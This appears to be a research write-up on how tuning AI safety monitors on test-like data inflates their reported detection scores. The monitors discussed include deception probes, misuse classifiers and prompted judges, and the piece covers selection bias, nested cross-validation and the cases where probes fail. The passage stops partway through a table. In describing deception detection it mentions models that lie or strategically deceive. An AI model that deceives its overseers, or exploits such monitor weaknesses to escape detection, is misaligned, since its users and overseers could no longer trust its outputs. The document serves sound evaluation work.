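# How tuning on test-like data inflates the measured performance of AI safety monitors

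## What a safety monitor is and which choices stand behind its score

A safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raises an alarm when the score is high. AI companies use monitors to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and researchers are developing others to detect models that lie to their users or sabotage their tasks. Builders must choose each monitor's settings, such as which part of the model it reads and what score triggers the alarm. They usually test the finished monitor on labelled examples and publish how well it separated the harmful from the harmless. If they also used those examples, or similar ones, to choose the settings, the published figure tends to be higher than what the monitor will achieve on unlabelled cases.

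For example, a builder might want to detect lying in a language model with 32 layers, which process text one after another. The detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces. The builder does not know which layer carries the signal best, so they train one probe per layer and score all 32 on a dataset of honest and deceptive answers. The layer 14 probe scores highest, at 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the builder's paper reports 0.81 as the probe's performance. The number is accurate, but the builder chose layer 14 using labels that show which answers are deceptive, and no such labels exist for the conversations the probe is meant to monitor.

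Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layer 12 of the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B by comparing layers on the training data alone, so that the choice could not bias the evaluation sets. On held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, three of their five probes scored a perfect 1.000. On a different dataset, Roleplaying, in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie, the best of the five scored 0.706. If they had picked each probe's layer by its score on Roleplaying, the scores there could only have stayed the same or risen, and readers could not have known how much of any rise would hold on new conversations.

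### From text to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight learned in training and adds up the products, which gives the token a score. Since a conversation may contain thousands of tokens and the monitor needs one score, a pooling rule then combines them, for instance by taking the average, the last token or the highest value. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version, with averaging, as

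f = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ, with an alarm when σ(f + b) > τ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ the activations of token j, w the learned weights and b a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold above which a score sets off the alarm.

The pooling rule can greatly affect a monitor's error rates. Averaging dilutes a single harmful request in a very long prompt, and the averaging linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99.13% of such attacks. Taking the peak of a moving average over the token scores instead reduced the misses to 1.73%, but it raised the share of ordinary long prompts that triggered an alarm from 0.5% to 13.55%.

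A more elaborate monitor follows the same steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters that runs alongside Beam, a large language model from the company Reflection AI. The probe updates its score at every token, using a running memory of the conversation so far. In one harmful request, the score starts near zero and climbs as the user's purpose becomes clear, and the alarm goes off at the first token above the threshold. Alfano and colleagues set that threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. They divided the test conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and at this threshold the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks.

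A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives the text and written instructions, the prompt, and replies with a verdict or a number. It does not use activations. Alfano and colleagues gave three such models the same instructions and asked for a harmfulness score from 0 to 100. The judge built on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks under the same 5% allowance. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used judges on the same scale to rate each step that an AI agent takes, from a transcript that leaves out the agent's private reasoning. Someone has to choose the judge model, the wording of its instructions and how much of the transcript to include. The wording does not always make much difference. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their detection prompt, saw no significant improvement and kept the original. When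 scores are whole numbers, many cases can tie on one value, and lowering the threshold by a single point may then trigger many alarms at once.

A guard classifier is a language model that its developer has already trained to sort requests or replies into safe and unsafe. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with five guards: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. Users don't have to train a guard, but they still have to choose one. ShieldGemma did best at recognising harmful requests and Granite Guardian at recognising harmful replies, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they selected both the best guard for each task and the probe design after seeing the evaluation scores. The two tasks can also have opposite correct answers for the same exchange. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence,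 the model refused, so a probe for harmful requests correctly gave the exchange a high score (0.998) and a probe for harmful replies correctly gave it a low one (0.069).

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor has scored ten conversations, and somebody has checked which of them were harmful.

| Case | True label | Score | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.96 | alarm | alarm |
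| B | harmful | 0.91 | alarm | alarm |
| C | harmless | 0.84 | – | alarm |
| D | harmful | 0.77 | – | alarm |
| E | harmful | 0.62 | – | alarm |
| F | harmless | 0.55 | – | – |
| G | harmless | 0.41 | – | – |
| H | harmful | 0.33 | – | – |
| I | harmless | 0.20 | – | – |
| J | harmless | 0.08 | – | – |

The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates can be calculated only after someone chooses a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor flags two of the five harmful cases and no harmless ones, so the detection rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 0%. At 0.6, it flags four of the five harmful cases and one of the five harmless ones, so the rates are 80% and 20%.

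AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, and the harmful case scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, researchers like it for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales, and Bajwa and Poesio give this reason for using it. For the same reason, a good AUROC does not guarantee a working alarm. If every score in the table were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but the highest score would be 0.48 and a threshold of 0.6 would never produce an alarm.

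AUROC's second limitation is that it counts all parts of the ranking equally, whereas a deployed monitor must raise very few false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would raise 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds. A monitor with a higher AUROC can even do worse at low false positive rates. On a set of short, isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe of Alfano and colleagues had the highest AUROC of all the monitors they compared, at 0.962, but all three prompted judges did better at false positive rates below 10%.

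A detection rate also depends on the dataset. The probe that had caught 93.1% of harmful chunks caught 78.7% of the harmful requests among those isolated requests, at thresholds fixed beforehand. The false positive rate also changed. Alfano and colleagues aimed for 5%, and the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations from the original collection but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from elsewhere.

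### Settings, and the data used to choose them

Training sets a probe's weights, but a person or a search procedure has to choose the layer, the pooling rule and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small). Settings chosen this way are called hyperparameters. The prompt is also a hyperparameter, for probes as well as judges. Researchers often create training examples for a deception probe by putting an instruction to be honest or deceptive in front of the same factual statement, and they have to choose the wording of those instructions. A complete set of choices, including the threshold, is called a configuration.

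A modest study with 32 layers, 5 pooling rules and 20 prompts has 32 × 5 × 20 = 3,200 configurations, even without varying the regularisation or the threshold. Published studies reach this order of magnitude. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, wrote 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and trained 2,000 probes that differed in instructions, training facts, choice of tokens and layer. One sweep by Li and colleagues, over every layer and four reading positions in several models, has 2,784 cells.

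Machine learning researchers divide their labelled data into three parts so that they can choose among candidates without biasing the final test. They fit the weights on the training data, compare configurations and set thresholds on the validation data, and use the test data only to measure the result. Alfano and colleagues, for example, had 52,387 conversations for training, 6,390 for validation and 6,282 for testing. The division protects the final figure only if the test labels influence no choice. A configuration or threshold is locked if its builder fixed it before looking at the test labels and did not change it afterwards.

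The three parts can be cleanly divided and still closely resemble one another. If they are random slices of one collection, settings chosen on the validation data will suit that collection and therefore do well on the test data. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between the parts, and they drew validation and test data from different distributions to avoid tuning their thresholds on the kind of data used for the final measurement. For instance, none of their harmless validation prompts involved coding, while all the corresponding test prompts did. They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best validation result. Another of the 100 often did much better on the test data, but they could not have identified it without the test labels.

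It therefore helps to distinguish source data from target data. Source data is the labelled data that a builder trains a monitor on and may use freely. Target data comes from the setting where the monitor is tested or is meant to work. For any choice that affects a published score, the question is what the person deploying the monitor would have known when the choice was made.

A deployer could have chosen layer 12 as Bajwa and Poesio did, since the same training data would have been available. A case from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is less clear. They tested eight published probes on answers that models gave while playing personas such as a flat-earther, and they generally chose each probe's layer using held-out examples from its own training set. For two probes, this method selected very early layers, 4 and 5. They instead chose the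 layers for these probes using a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, which selected layers 22 and 36, and they acknowledge that this gave the two probes an advantage. A deployer could have obtained the same dataset, but might not have known that role-play was the right thing to tune on.

Natarajan and colleagues show how choosing a probe by its results on the test data can raise the reported score. Their default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. A single probe selected on 150 held-out examples from three of those datasets averaged 0.721. When they instead reported the best candidate for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797. They describe this last figure as a ceiling from an after-the-fact "oracle" analysis, although they also argue, from experiments on synthetic data, that a deployer who knows the type of deception in advance could come near it. Oracle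 selection means choosing a configuration by its score on labelled target data. It can raise a reported figure both because the best of many candidates may have scored well by luck and because the choice uses knowledge of the target data.

### Why the absolute figure matters

Inflation does little damage when researchers only want to know which of two designs is better, as long as it affects both equally. It matters more for a decision to deploy, which may rest on the stated share of harmful cases caught. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models reports that the safeguards achieved an early 93.5% recall on key prompts from testers who attempted tasks related to possible future biological threats. The card also summarises an internal report on safeguards that informed the company's decision to make the models generally available. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates a model as "Critical"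 in cybersecurity, the first to receive that rating, and bases the case for release partly on classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised.

A monitor that detects 93.5% of harmful prompts misses 6.5% of them. If it detected, hypothetically, only 87% of unfamiliar harmful prompts, its detection rate would fall by just 6.5 percentage points, but its miss rate would double to 13%.

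Deployers could check such figures themselves if they had plenty of labelled examples of the behaviour they fear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the examples it needs to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Such examples are hard to label because a model can say something false without trying to mislead anyone. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be following a reflex, and one that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing along. In one test from a widely used honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the President, and it answered with stage directions about its own posture and gaze, as a novelist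 might. The benchmark's labelling rule would count that reply as dishonest. Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it so hard to persuade otherwise that they thought "belief" a better description than "lie".

A model's written reasoning can settle some of these cases, since a model that states its intention to deceive leaves little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that labels based on written reasoning would count any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, including the kind that a detector of internal activations is supposed to find.

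Hollinsworth and colleagues focused on a narrower target, statements that the model itself believes to be false, and assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts. Their collection shows that a large dataset is possible, but the shortage remains because, as they write, "models rarely spontaneously deceive", and they had to construct most of the material. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which they added a follow-up question such as whether the assistant had answered accurately. They describe the whole collection as largely artificial.

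Builders of misuse monitors can find real examples more easily, since people do send harmful requests. More than half of the training conversations that Alfano and colleagues used came from actual deployment. However, another language model labeled the data by answering a series of policy questions, and the researchers left a chunk out of both training and evaluation when the answers did not settle on one verdict. The 93.1% therefore describes performance on cases that were clear enough to label, and the ambiguous ones may well be harder.

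When examples are scarce, builders may also be tempted to use the same ones for both validation and testing. AI Liar, one of the deception datasets on which Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes, has 54 examples, of which 27 are deceptive. A builder who set aside half for validation would have 13 or 14 deceptive examples left for testing, and each would change the detection rate by more than seven percentage points.

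## How picking the best of many scores inflates the result, and by how much

A monitor's test score is an estimate of its true score, the one it would get on an endless supply of conversations. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the AUROC measured on a hundred conversations will be somewhat higher or lower, depending on which hundred the tester happened to collect. This difference is the sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. If the tester fixes a single configuration in advance, errors in either direction balance out over many possible test sets, so the score is right on average.

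The errors no longer balance out once a builder compares many configurations and reports the highest score. If 32 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, their scores on the hundred conversations will still differ, and the top scorer will be the probe with the most favourable error. Each score taken alone is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the 32 is biased upwards.

### How large the excess is

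Write the score of candidate i as

sᵢ = aᵢ + eᵢ

where aᵢ is its true performance and eᵢ its sampling error, which averages zero and has standard error σ. If all k candidates have the same true performance a, the highest score is a plus the largest of the k errors. Sampling errors of this kind roughly follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they are also independent of one another, the expected excess is

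E[highest score] − a ≈ σ · mₖ

where mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For very large k, mₖ approaches √(2 ln k). At the sizes that matter here this shortcut is too high (it gives 2.63 for 32 candidates, where the correct value is 2.07), so the figures below use the exact values.

The standard error of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of test cases. Hanley and McNeil's widely used formula is

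σ² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the true AUROC, n₁ the number of harmful cases and n₀ the number of harmless ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random harmful cases both outscore the same harmless one, and Q₀ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one harmful case outscores two harmless ones. For A = 0.80 these are 0.667 and 0.711. With 50 cases of each kind,

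σ² = (0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 49 × 0.0711) / 2,500 ≈ 0.00198

and σ is about 0.045. With 500 of each, σ is about 0.014. Multiplying by mₖ gives the expected excess.

| Independent candidates (k) | Expected maximum (mₖ) | Excess with 50 + 50 cases | Excess with 500 + 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
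| 100 | 2.51 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.144 | 0.045 |

A builder who tests 32 independent, equally good probes on 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases should therefore expect to report about 0.89 when the truth is 0.80. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 32 to 1,000 raises it by a little more than half. Test size matters more, since ten times as many cases cut the excess by a factor of about three. (The bottom row is only rough for the smaller test set, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the bell curve fits badly near that limit.)

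Some safety datasets are smaller than anything in the table. AI Liar, a deception dataset, has 27 deceptive and 27 honest examples. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error on this dataset is about 0.061, and the best of 32 such independent probes would score about 0.93 on average. Detection rates are noisier still, because only the harmful cases count towards them. With 50 harmful cases, a fixed threshold and a true detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent monitors would beat its true rate by about 12 points on average.

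### Why real candidates inflate the score less

The average inflation is largest when all the candidates are equally good. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so σ · mₖ is an upper limit on the average inflation for a given number of independent candidates. If one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other 31 are no better than guessing, the good layer will almost always score highest, and its error will be close to zero on average. Chance affects the choice only among candidates whose true performances are within a standard error or two of one another.

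Errors are also far from independent, since the builder scores every candidate on the same test cases. An unusually obvious lie raises all 32 scores together. Suppose that a share ρ of the variance of each candidate's error is common to all of them. The common part moves every score alike, so it cannot help one candidate to beat another, and it averages zero. Only the rest of the error contributes to the excess, which becomes

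σ · √(1 − ρ) · mₖ

With ρ = 0.9, the excess for 32 candidates on the smaller test set falls from 0.092 to 0.029. The effective number of candidates, meaning the number of independent candidates that would produce the same excess, is between two and three. With ρ = 0.5, the excess is 0.065 and the effective number is eight or nine.

Neighbouring layers of a language model are likely to have highly correlated errors, because each layer adds its output to what it received from the layer before, so adjacent layers contain much the same information. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained linear probes to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and ranked the layers of three language models on three datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the five best layers were 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93. Across the nine combinations of model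 and dataset, averaging the predictions of the five best layers improved on single layers by only 0.0004 to 0.0086. Averaging would have helped more if the layers' errors had been unrelated. Picking the best of 32 layers therefore inflates the result less than picking the best of 32 unrelated detectors would. Adding a different kind of choice to the sweep, such as the pooling rule, probably raises the effective number of independent scores more than adding further layers does.

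### Optimism and the selection gap

Researchers measure the inflation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Optimism is the reported score of the chosen configuration minus its expected score on fresh data from the same distribution. The selection gap is the best test score among all candidates minus the test score of the candidate chosen without using the test labels.

Suppose the layer 14 probe has the highest test score, 0.81, but would score 0.76 on fresh conversations of the same kind. Its optimism is 0.05. A builder who looked only at the validation data would have picked the layer 17 probe, which scores 0.78 on the test set, so the selection gap is 0.81 − 0.78 = 0.03. Anyone with the test scores and the validation choice can calculate the gap, and it can never be negative. Optimism has to be estimated because it depends on data that the builder has not collected.

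The two are related. Because the validation choice did not use the test labels, the test score of the candidate it picked is right on average. It follows that, averaged over many test sets,

selection gap = optimism + (true performance of the test-chosen candidate − true performance of the validation-chosen candidate)

When the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, choosing on either set gives equally good candidates on average, and the average gap equals the average optimism. When the validation set is much smaller than the test set, choosing with the test labels gives a truly better candidate on average. Part of the gap is then real performance that the builder missed because they had too little validation data, so the gap overstates the optimism.

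### Nested cross-validation

Statisticians have long known about this bias, and much of the evidence comes from medical research, where datasets are often too small to divide into three parts. Researchers there rely on cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five equal folds, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. They then average the five scores, so every example counts toward the result and no classifier is tested on its own training data.

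That average is a fair estimate for one configuration, but not if the researcher computes it for many configurations and reports only the best result. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) demonstrated this using random datasets whose two classes had identical distributions, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on these datasets by minimising the cross-validated error. The minimised error was considerably below 50%, which wrongly suggested that the classifiers could tell the classes apart.

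Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, explain the effect in terms of the variance of the score used for selection. They show that low variance is at least as important as unbiasedness, the property researchers often prize. When a score varies a lot from sample to sample, the search can fit the noise in one sample, much as a classifier with too many weights fits the noise in its training data. In the notation used above, the search can exploit more error when σ is large.

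Nested cross-validation removes the bias by putting the whole choice inside the part of the data that counts as training data. For a probe with 32 possible layers it works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation for each of the 32 layers and pick the layer with the best average score.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four folds, and score it on the fold set aside in step 1.
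4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds in turn, and average the five scores.

The labels in an outer fold don't influence which layer the builder tests on that fold. The five rounds may pick different layers, which is fine because the final average measures the performance of the procedure "search 32 layers and keep the best", not of any one layer. To build the monitor, the builder runs the same search once more on all the data.

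Varma and Simon (2006) found that nested cross-validation gave an almost unbiased estimate of the error. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes that the statistician Stone had already defined the same procedure, under the name "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice", and that the 2006 paper was important for showing how large the bias can be in practice. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) reports simulations on random noise in which nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test data both stayed at chance level, however small the sample. Only the methods that pooled training and test data during validation gave over-optimistic results.

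Nested cross-validation requires extra training. With five outer folds, three inner folds and 32 layers, the search takes 480 fits and the final scores take five more. That would be prohibitive for a large neural network, but linear probes train quickly. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to cross-validate every layer of a model on 5,000 examples.

### Measured gaps

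The most direct measurement of the selection gap comes from ordinary image and text classifiers. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) used five benchmarks and eight network architectures for each, with 30 runs for each of the 40 pairs. Each run used a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, and trained the architecture with 30 randomly chosen configurations. The selection gap is the difference in test score between the configuration that did best on the test set and the one that did best on the validation set. The experiment required 36,000 trained models.

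The average gaps ranged from about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to 2.8 points for one architecture on RTE (judging whether one text follows from another). The other benchmarks were MNIST-1D (short signals modelled on handwritten digits), MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical).

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gap (points) | Range over eight architectures | Standard error (points) |
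|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2.1 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test examples, √(p(1 − p)/n), with p set to the average accuracy on each benchmark. The average gap shrinks as the standard error does. It is between 0.5 and 1 standard errors on all five benchmarks, even though the largest test set is more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

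Thirty independent candidates of equal merit would produce an excess of 2.04 standard errors. The measured gaps are a quarter to a half of that theoretical ceiling, but the candidates were neither equal nor independent. The gap was exactly zero in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D, almost always because the same configuration came first on both the validation and the test set. On MRPC, where this happened much less often, the gap was larger relative to the standard error. No single setting explained the gap. The learning rate accounted for 24–32% of the variation in the gap that Fregonara and colleagues could attribute to individual settings, and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights, accounted for another 16–28%. Trying several seeds and keeping the best can therefore inflate the result, just as tuning other settings can.

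A further test confirms that the gap on CIFAR-10 was luck. Fregonara and colleagues rescored the chosen configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected to replicate the original. The configurations chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so the earlier advantage of about 0.12 points from choosing on the test set had vanished. Choosing configurations by their CIFAR-10.1 scores produced a larger advantage, about 0.4 points, as the theory predicts for a smaller test set.

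Choosing a layer for a probe can produce much larger gaps. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied six neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity. They fitted a linear probe at each internal stage of each network, as a developer might when building a deception probe for a language model. They then compared the best test score from any stage with the test score of the stage that the validation data would have selected. They did this on three datasets, using both the trained network and an untrained copy, for a total of 36 cases. Choosing on the test set added 0.034 to the score on average and 0.191 at most.

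Test size again explains much of the spread. The average gap was 0.075 on a dataset with 159 test recordings, 0.016 on one with 1,152 and 0.011 on one with 2,600. But the gaps on the smallest dataset are too big for the simple formula to explain. If its 159 recordings were independent and evenly divided between the two classes, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.025, and a gap of 0.191 would be more than seven times that. The recordings, however, are five-second windows from only four people. Windows from the same person resemble one another, so the test set contains much less information than 159 independent recordings would. A layer that happens to suit those four people will score very well. The same problem can arise with safety data if many test conversations come from one user, one scenario or one prompt template.

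Researchers often want to know whether an intermediate layer carries more information than the final one, and the way they choose the layer can also change the answer. If they choose it by test score, it can never score below the final layer, because the final layer is one of the candidates. In 9 of 36 cases, Jeon and colleagues found that an intermediate layer beat the final one when they chose by test score but lost to it by more than 0.01 when they chose by validation score. In one of these cases, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. An intermediate layer still had an advantage in 11 of the 36 cases when they chose by validation score.

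Two studies of probes on language models report small effects. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built probes from a few logic gates (and, or, not) acting on features of the model's activations, and tested them on 24 tasks such as recognising spam and toxic comments. An earlier version of their analysis picked the number of features by test accuracy. When they picked it on a validation set instead, the average accuracy of each of the eight methods they compared fell by 0 to 1.4 points.

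Even these figures probably overstate the optimism. The validation sets had only 100 examples each, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 80% accuracy. Ten of the 24 test sets had 3,975 examples each, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. On those ten tasks, the test labels identified the best number of features far more reliably than the validation labels did, so much of the loss is probably real performance that a builder with more validation data could have kept. Luck must have played a larger part on the three tasks with only 99 test examples each.

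Among the methods that lost accuracy, the smallest gap was 0.22 points, which came from picking the best of five standard classifiers for each task. The list was short, and its two strongest classifiers had almost the same average accuracy (83.76% and 83.82%), so a wrong choice between them made little difference.

Lee and colleagues checked their hallucination probe results with nested cross-validation (five outer and three inner folds). The AUROC estimates differed from those of ordinary cross-validation by at most 0.010. Conditions were close to ideal for keeping inflation small, because the datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, the candidates were neighbouring layers with similar errors, and the probes scored around 0.95, where the standard error is smaller than at 0.80. With 4,135 examples split evenly between the two classes, the standard error at 0.95 is about 0.0035, so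 picking the best of 32 independent, equally good candidates would inflate the score by only about 0.007.

Across these results, picking the best score inflates it by almost nothing with thousands of independent test cases and similar candidates, by one or two points with several hundred cases, and occasionally by a lot when the test set contains only a handful of independent sources. Deception datasets with a few dozen examples belong near the high end of this range.

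### The case that the danger is overstated

Fregonara and colleagues argue that the evidence does not justify how strongly machine learning textbooks condemn tuning on the test set. In 35 of their 40 pairs, the average selection gap was smaller than the run-to-run variation, meaning the standard deviation of the scores that the same architecture achieved with different data splits and starting weights. Drawing one new random split would often change the score by more than the selection gap. Choosing among 30 configurations also captured less than a tenth of the improvement available from training directly on the test examples, which produced between 98.9% and 100% accuracy.

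Their most important finding is that tuning every architecture on the test set hardly changed the rankings, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. The order was identical on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places. The two architectures in each pair differed by far less than the run-to-run variation, so their original order had meant little. The best architecture remained the best on all five benchmarks, so anyone using a leaderboard to choose an architecture would have made the same choice either way.

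The argument matters in practice because tuning on the reported data is common. Published scores for several influential models, including the language model BERT, come from the same examples that their developers used to choose the configuration, often because the official test labels were secret. A newcomer who tunes only on separate validation data is at a disadvantage against such results. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that the newcomer could also tune on the test set and say so, which would make the comparison fair, but they say they do not want to make the practice normal.

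The defence depends on everyone tuning on the same kind of data and trying a similar number of candidates. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one architecture at a time on the test set and left its rivals with their validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook at least one rival. On RTE, BERT rose from fifth place to third. Their experiment gave every architecture 30 configurations, but published monitors differ in how many candidates were tried. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes, whereas another group might try five. On a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases, the expected excess is 0.052 for the best of five independent candidates and 0.144 for the best of 1,000, so the larger search could win without finding a better monitor.

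Rankings can change even when every method is tuned on the test set. In Spanioli and David's comparison, the five most accurate methods kept their order and the other three reversed theirs, although they write that the order stayed the same. Of those three, the best under test-set selection lost 1.4 points under validation and came last, and the worst lost nothing and came first. The three were within about a point of one another, so the reversal mattered little here, but the most carefully tuned entries on a leaderboard often differ by no more than that.

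A selection gap can matter even when it is smaller than the variation between runs. Random variation goes in both directions, so averaging over more runs reduces it, but the gap always goes in the same direction, so averaging leaves it unchanged. For the best architecture on RTE, the gap was 1.26 points and the standard deviation between runs was 1.88. After 30 runs, the uncertainty of the average is only 1.88/√30, or about 0.34 points, while the average gap is still 1.26. A paper that reported the test-tuned average with this margin of error would give a narrow interval around an inflated value.

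Stable rankings also do little to help a company that decides whether to release a model based on the absolute detection rate. If selection inflates every candidate's score by five points, the company will still choose the right monitor, but it will underestimate how often that monitor fails.

Finally, these studies mostly measure the gap under conditions that keep it small. Fregonara and colleagues split a single pool of data at random, and Lee and colleagues made their folds the same way, so choosing with the test labels could gain little except luck. Deployment data generally comes from a different source. On CIFAR-10.1, whose collectors tried to match the original dataset as closely as they could, accuracy dropped by nearly eight points, some sixty times the selection gap, and the drop was the same for both ways of choosing. In a small pilot with 817 answers, Lee and colleagues took the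 direction in a model's activations that separated factual from hallucinated answers in prepared pairs and applied it to answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Nested cross-validation on the prepared pairs could not have detected this failure, because all its folds came from those pairs.

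## How labels from the target data change what is being measured

With enough test cases, luck has little effect on which layer scores highest. If a builder could score all 32 layers on a million labelled conversations, each score would be almost exactly right, and the highest would belong to the layer that really is best for those conversations. But the builder needed the labels to find that layer, so the reported score could still be too high for a monitor that has to work where there are no labels.

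### Luck and knowledge

Let S(c) be the true score of configuration c on the target data, and Ŝ(c) the score measured on a finite sample of that data. The oracle choice, o, is the configuration with the highest Ŝ. The source-only choice, s, is the configuration that the builder would have picked from the source data alone. If a paper reports Ŝ(o), but deployers will have to choose without target labels, the paper overstates the performance they will get by Ŝ(o) − S(s). Subtracting S(o) and adding it back splits this difference into two parts:

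Ŝ(o) − S(s) = [Ŝ(o) − S(o)] + [S(o) − S(s)]

The first bracket comes from luck. Its average is the optimism defined earlier, and it shrinks as the target sample grows. The second bracket is the real advantage of knowing the target labels. A larger sample makes the oracle choice more reliable, so on average this advantage grows until o is the best available candidate.

The layer 14 probe has a measured score of 0.81 and a true score of 0.76. Suppose the builder would have chosen layer 20 using only the source data, and that layer 20 has a true target score of 0.70. The measured score then overstates what the builder would have achieved without target labels by 0.11. Luck accounts for 0.05 of this, the difference between layer 14's measured and true scores. The other 0.06 is the real improvement from using target labels to choose the layer.

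The two parts tend to be large under different conditions. Luck inflates the score most when all candidates are equally good on the target, which makes the second bracket zero. Knowledge matters when the candidates differ a lot on the target and their ranking on the source data is wrong. If the target sample is very small, the second bracket can be negative, because noise may lead the builder to choose a worse candidate than they would have chosen using the source data.

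A careful builder might divide the target dataset in half, choose the configuration on the first half and report its score on the second. The labels in the second half were not used in the choice, so if the halves are independent, the score there equals S(o) on average. This removes the first bracket but leaves the second bracket unchanged, because both halves contain the same kinds of users, topics and prompt templates, and the builder has picked a configuration that suits them. Nested cross-validation inside the target dataset has the same limitation.

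An example without any noise isolates the second part. Suppose that a monitor faces two tasks, and that the scores below are exact.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Layer B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Best layer for each task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

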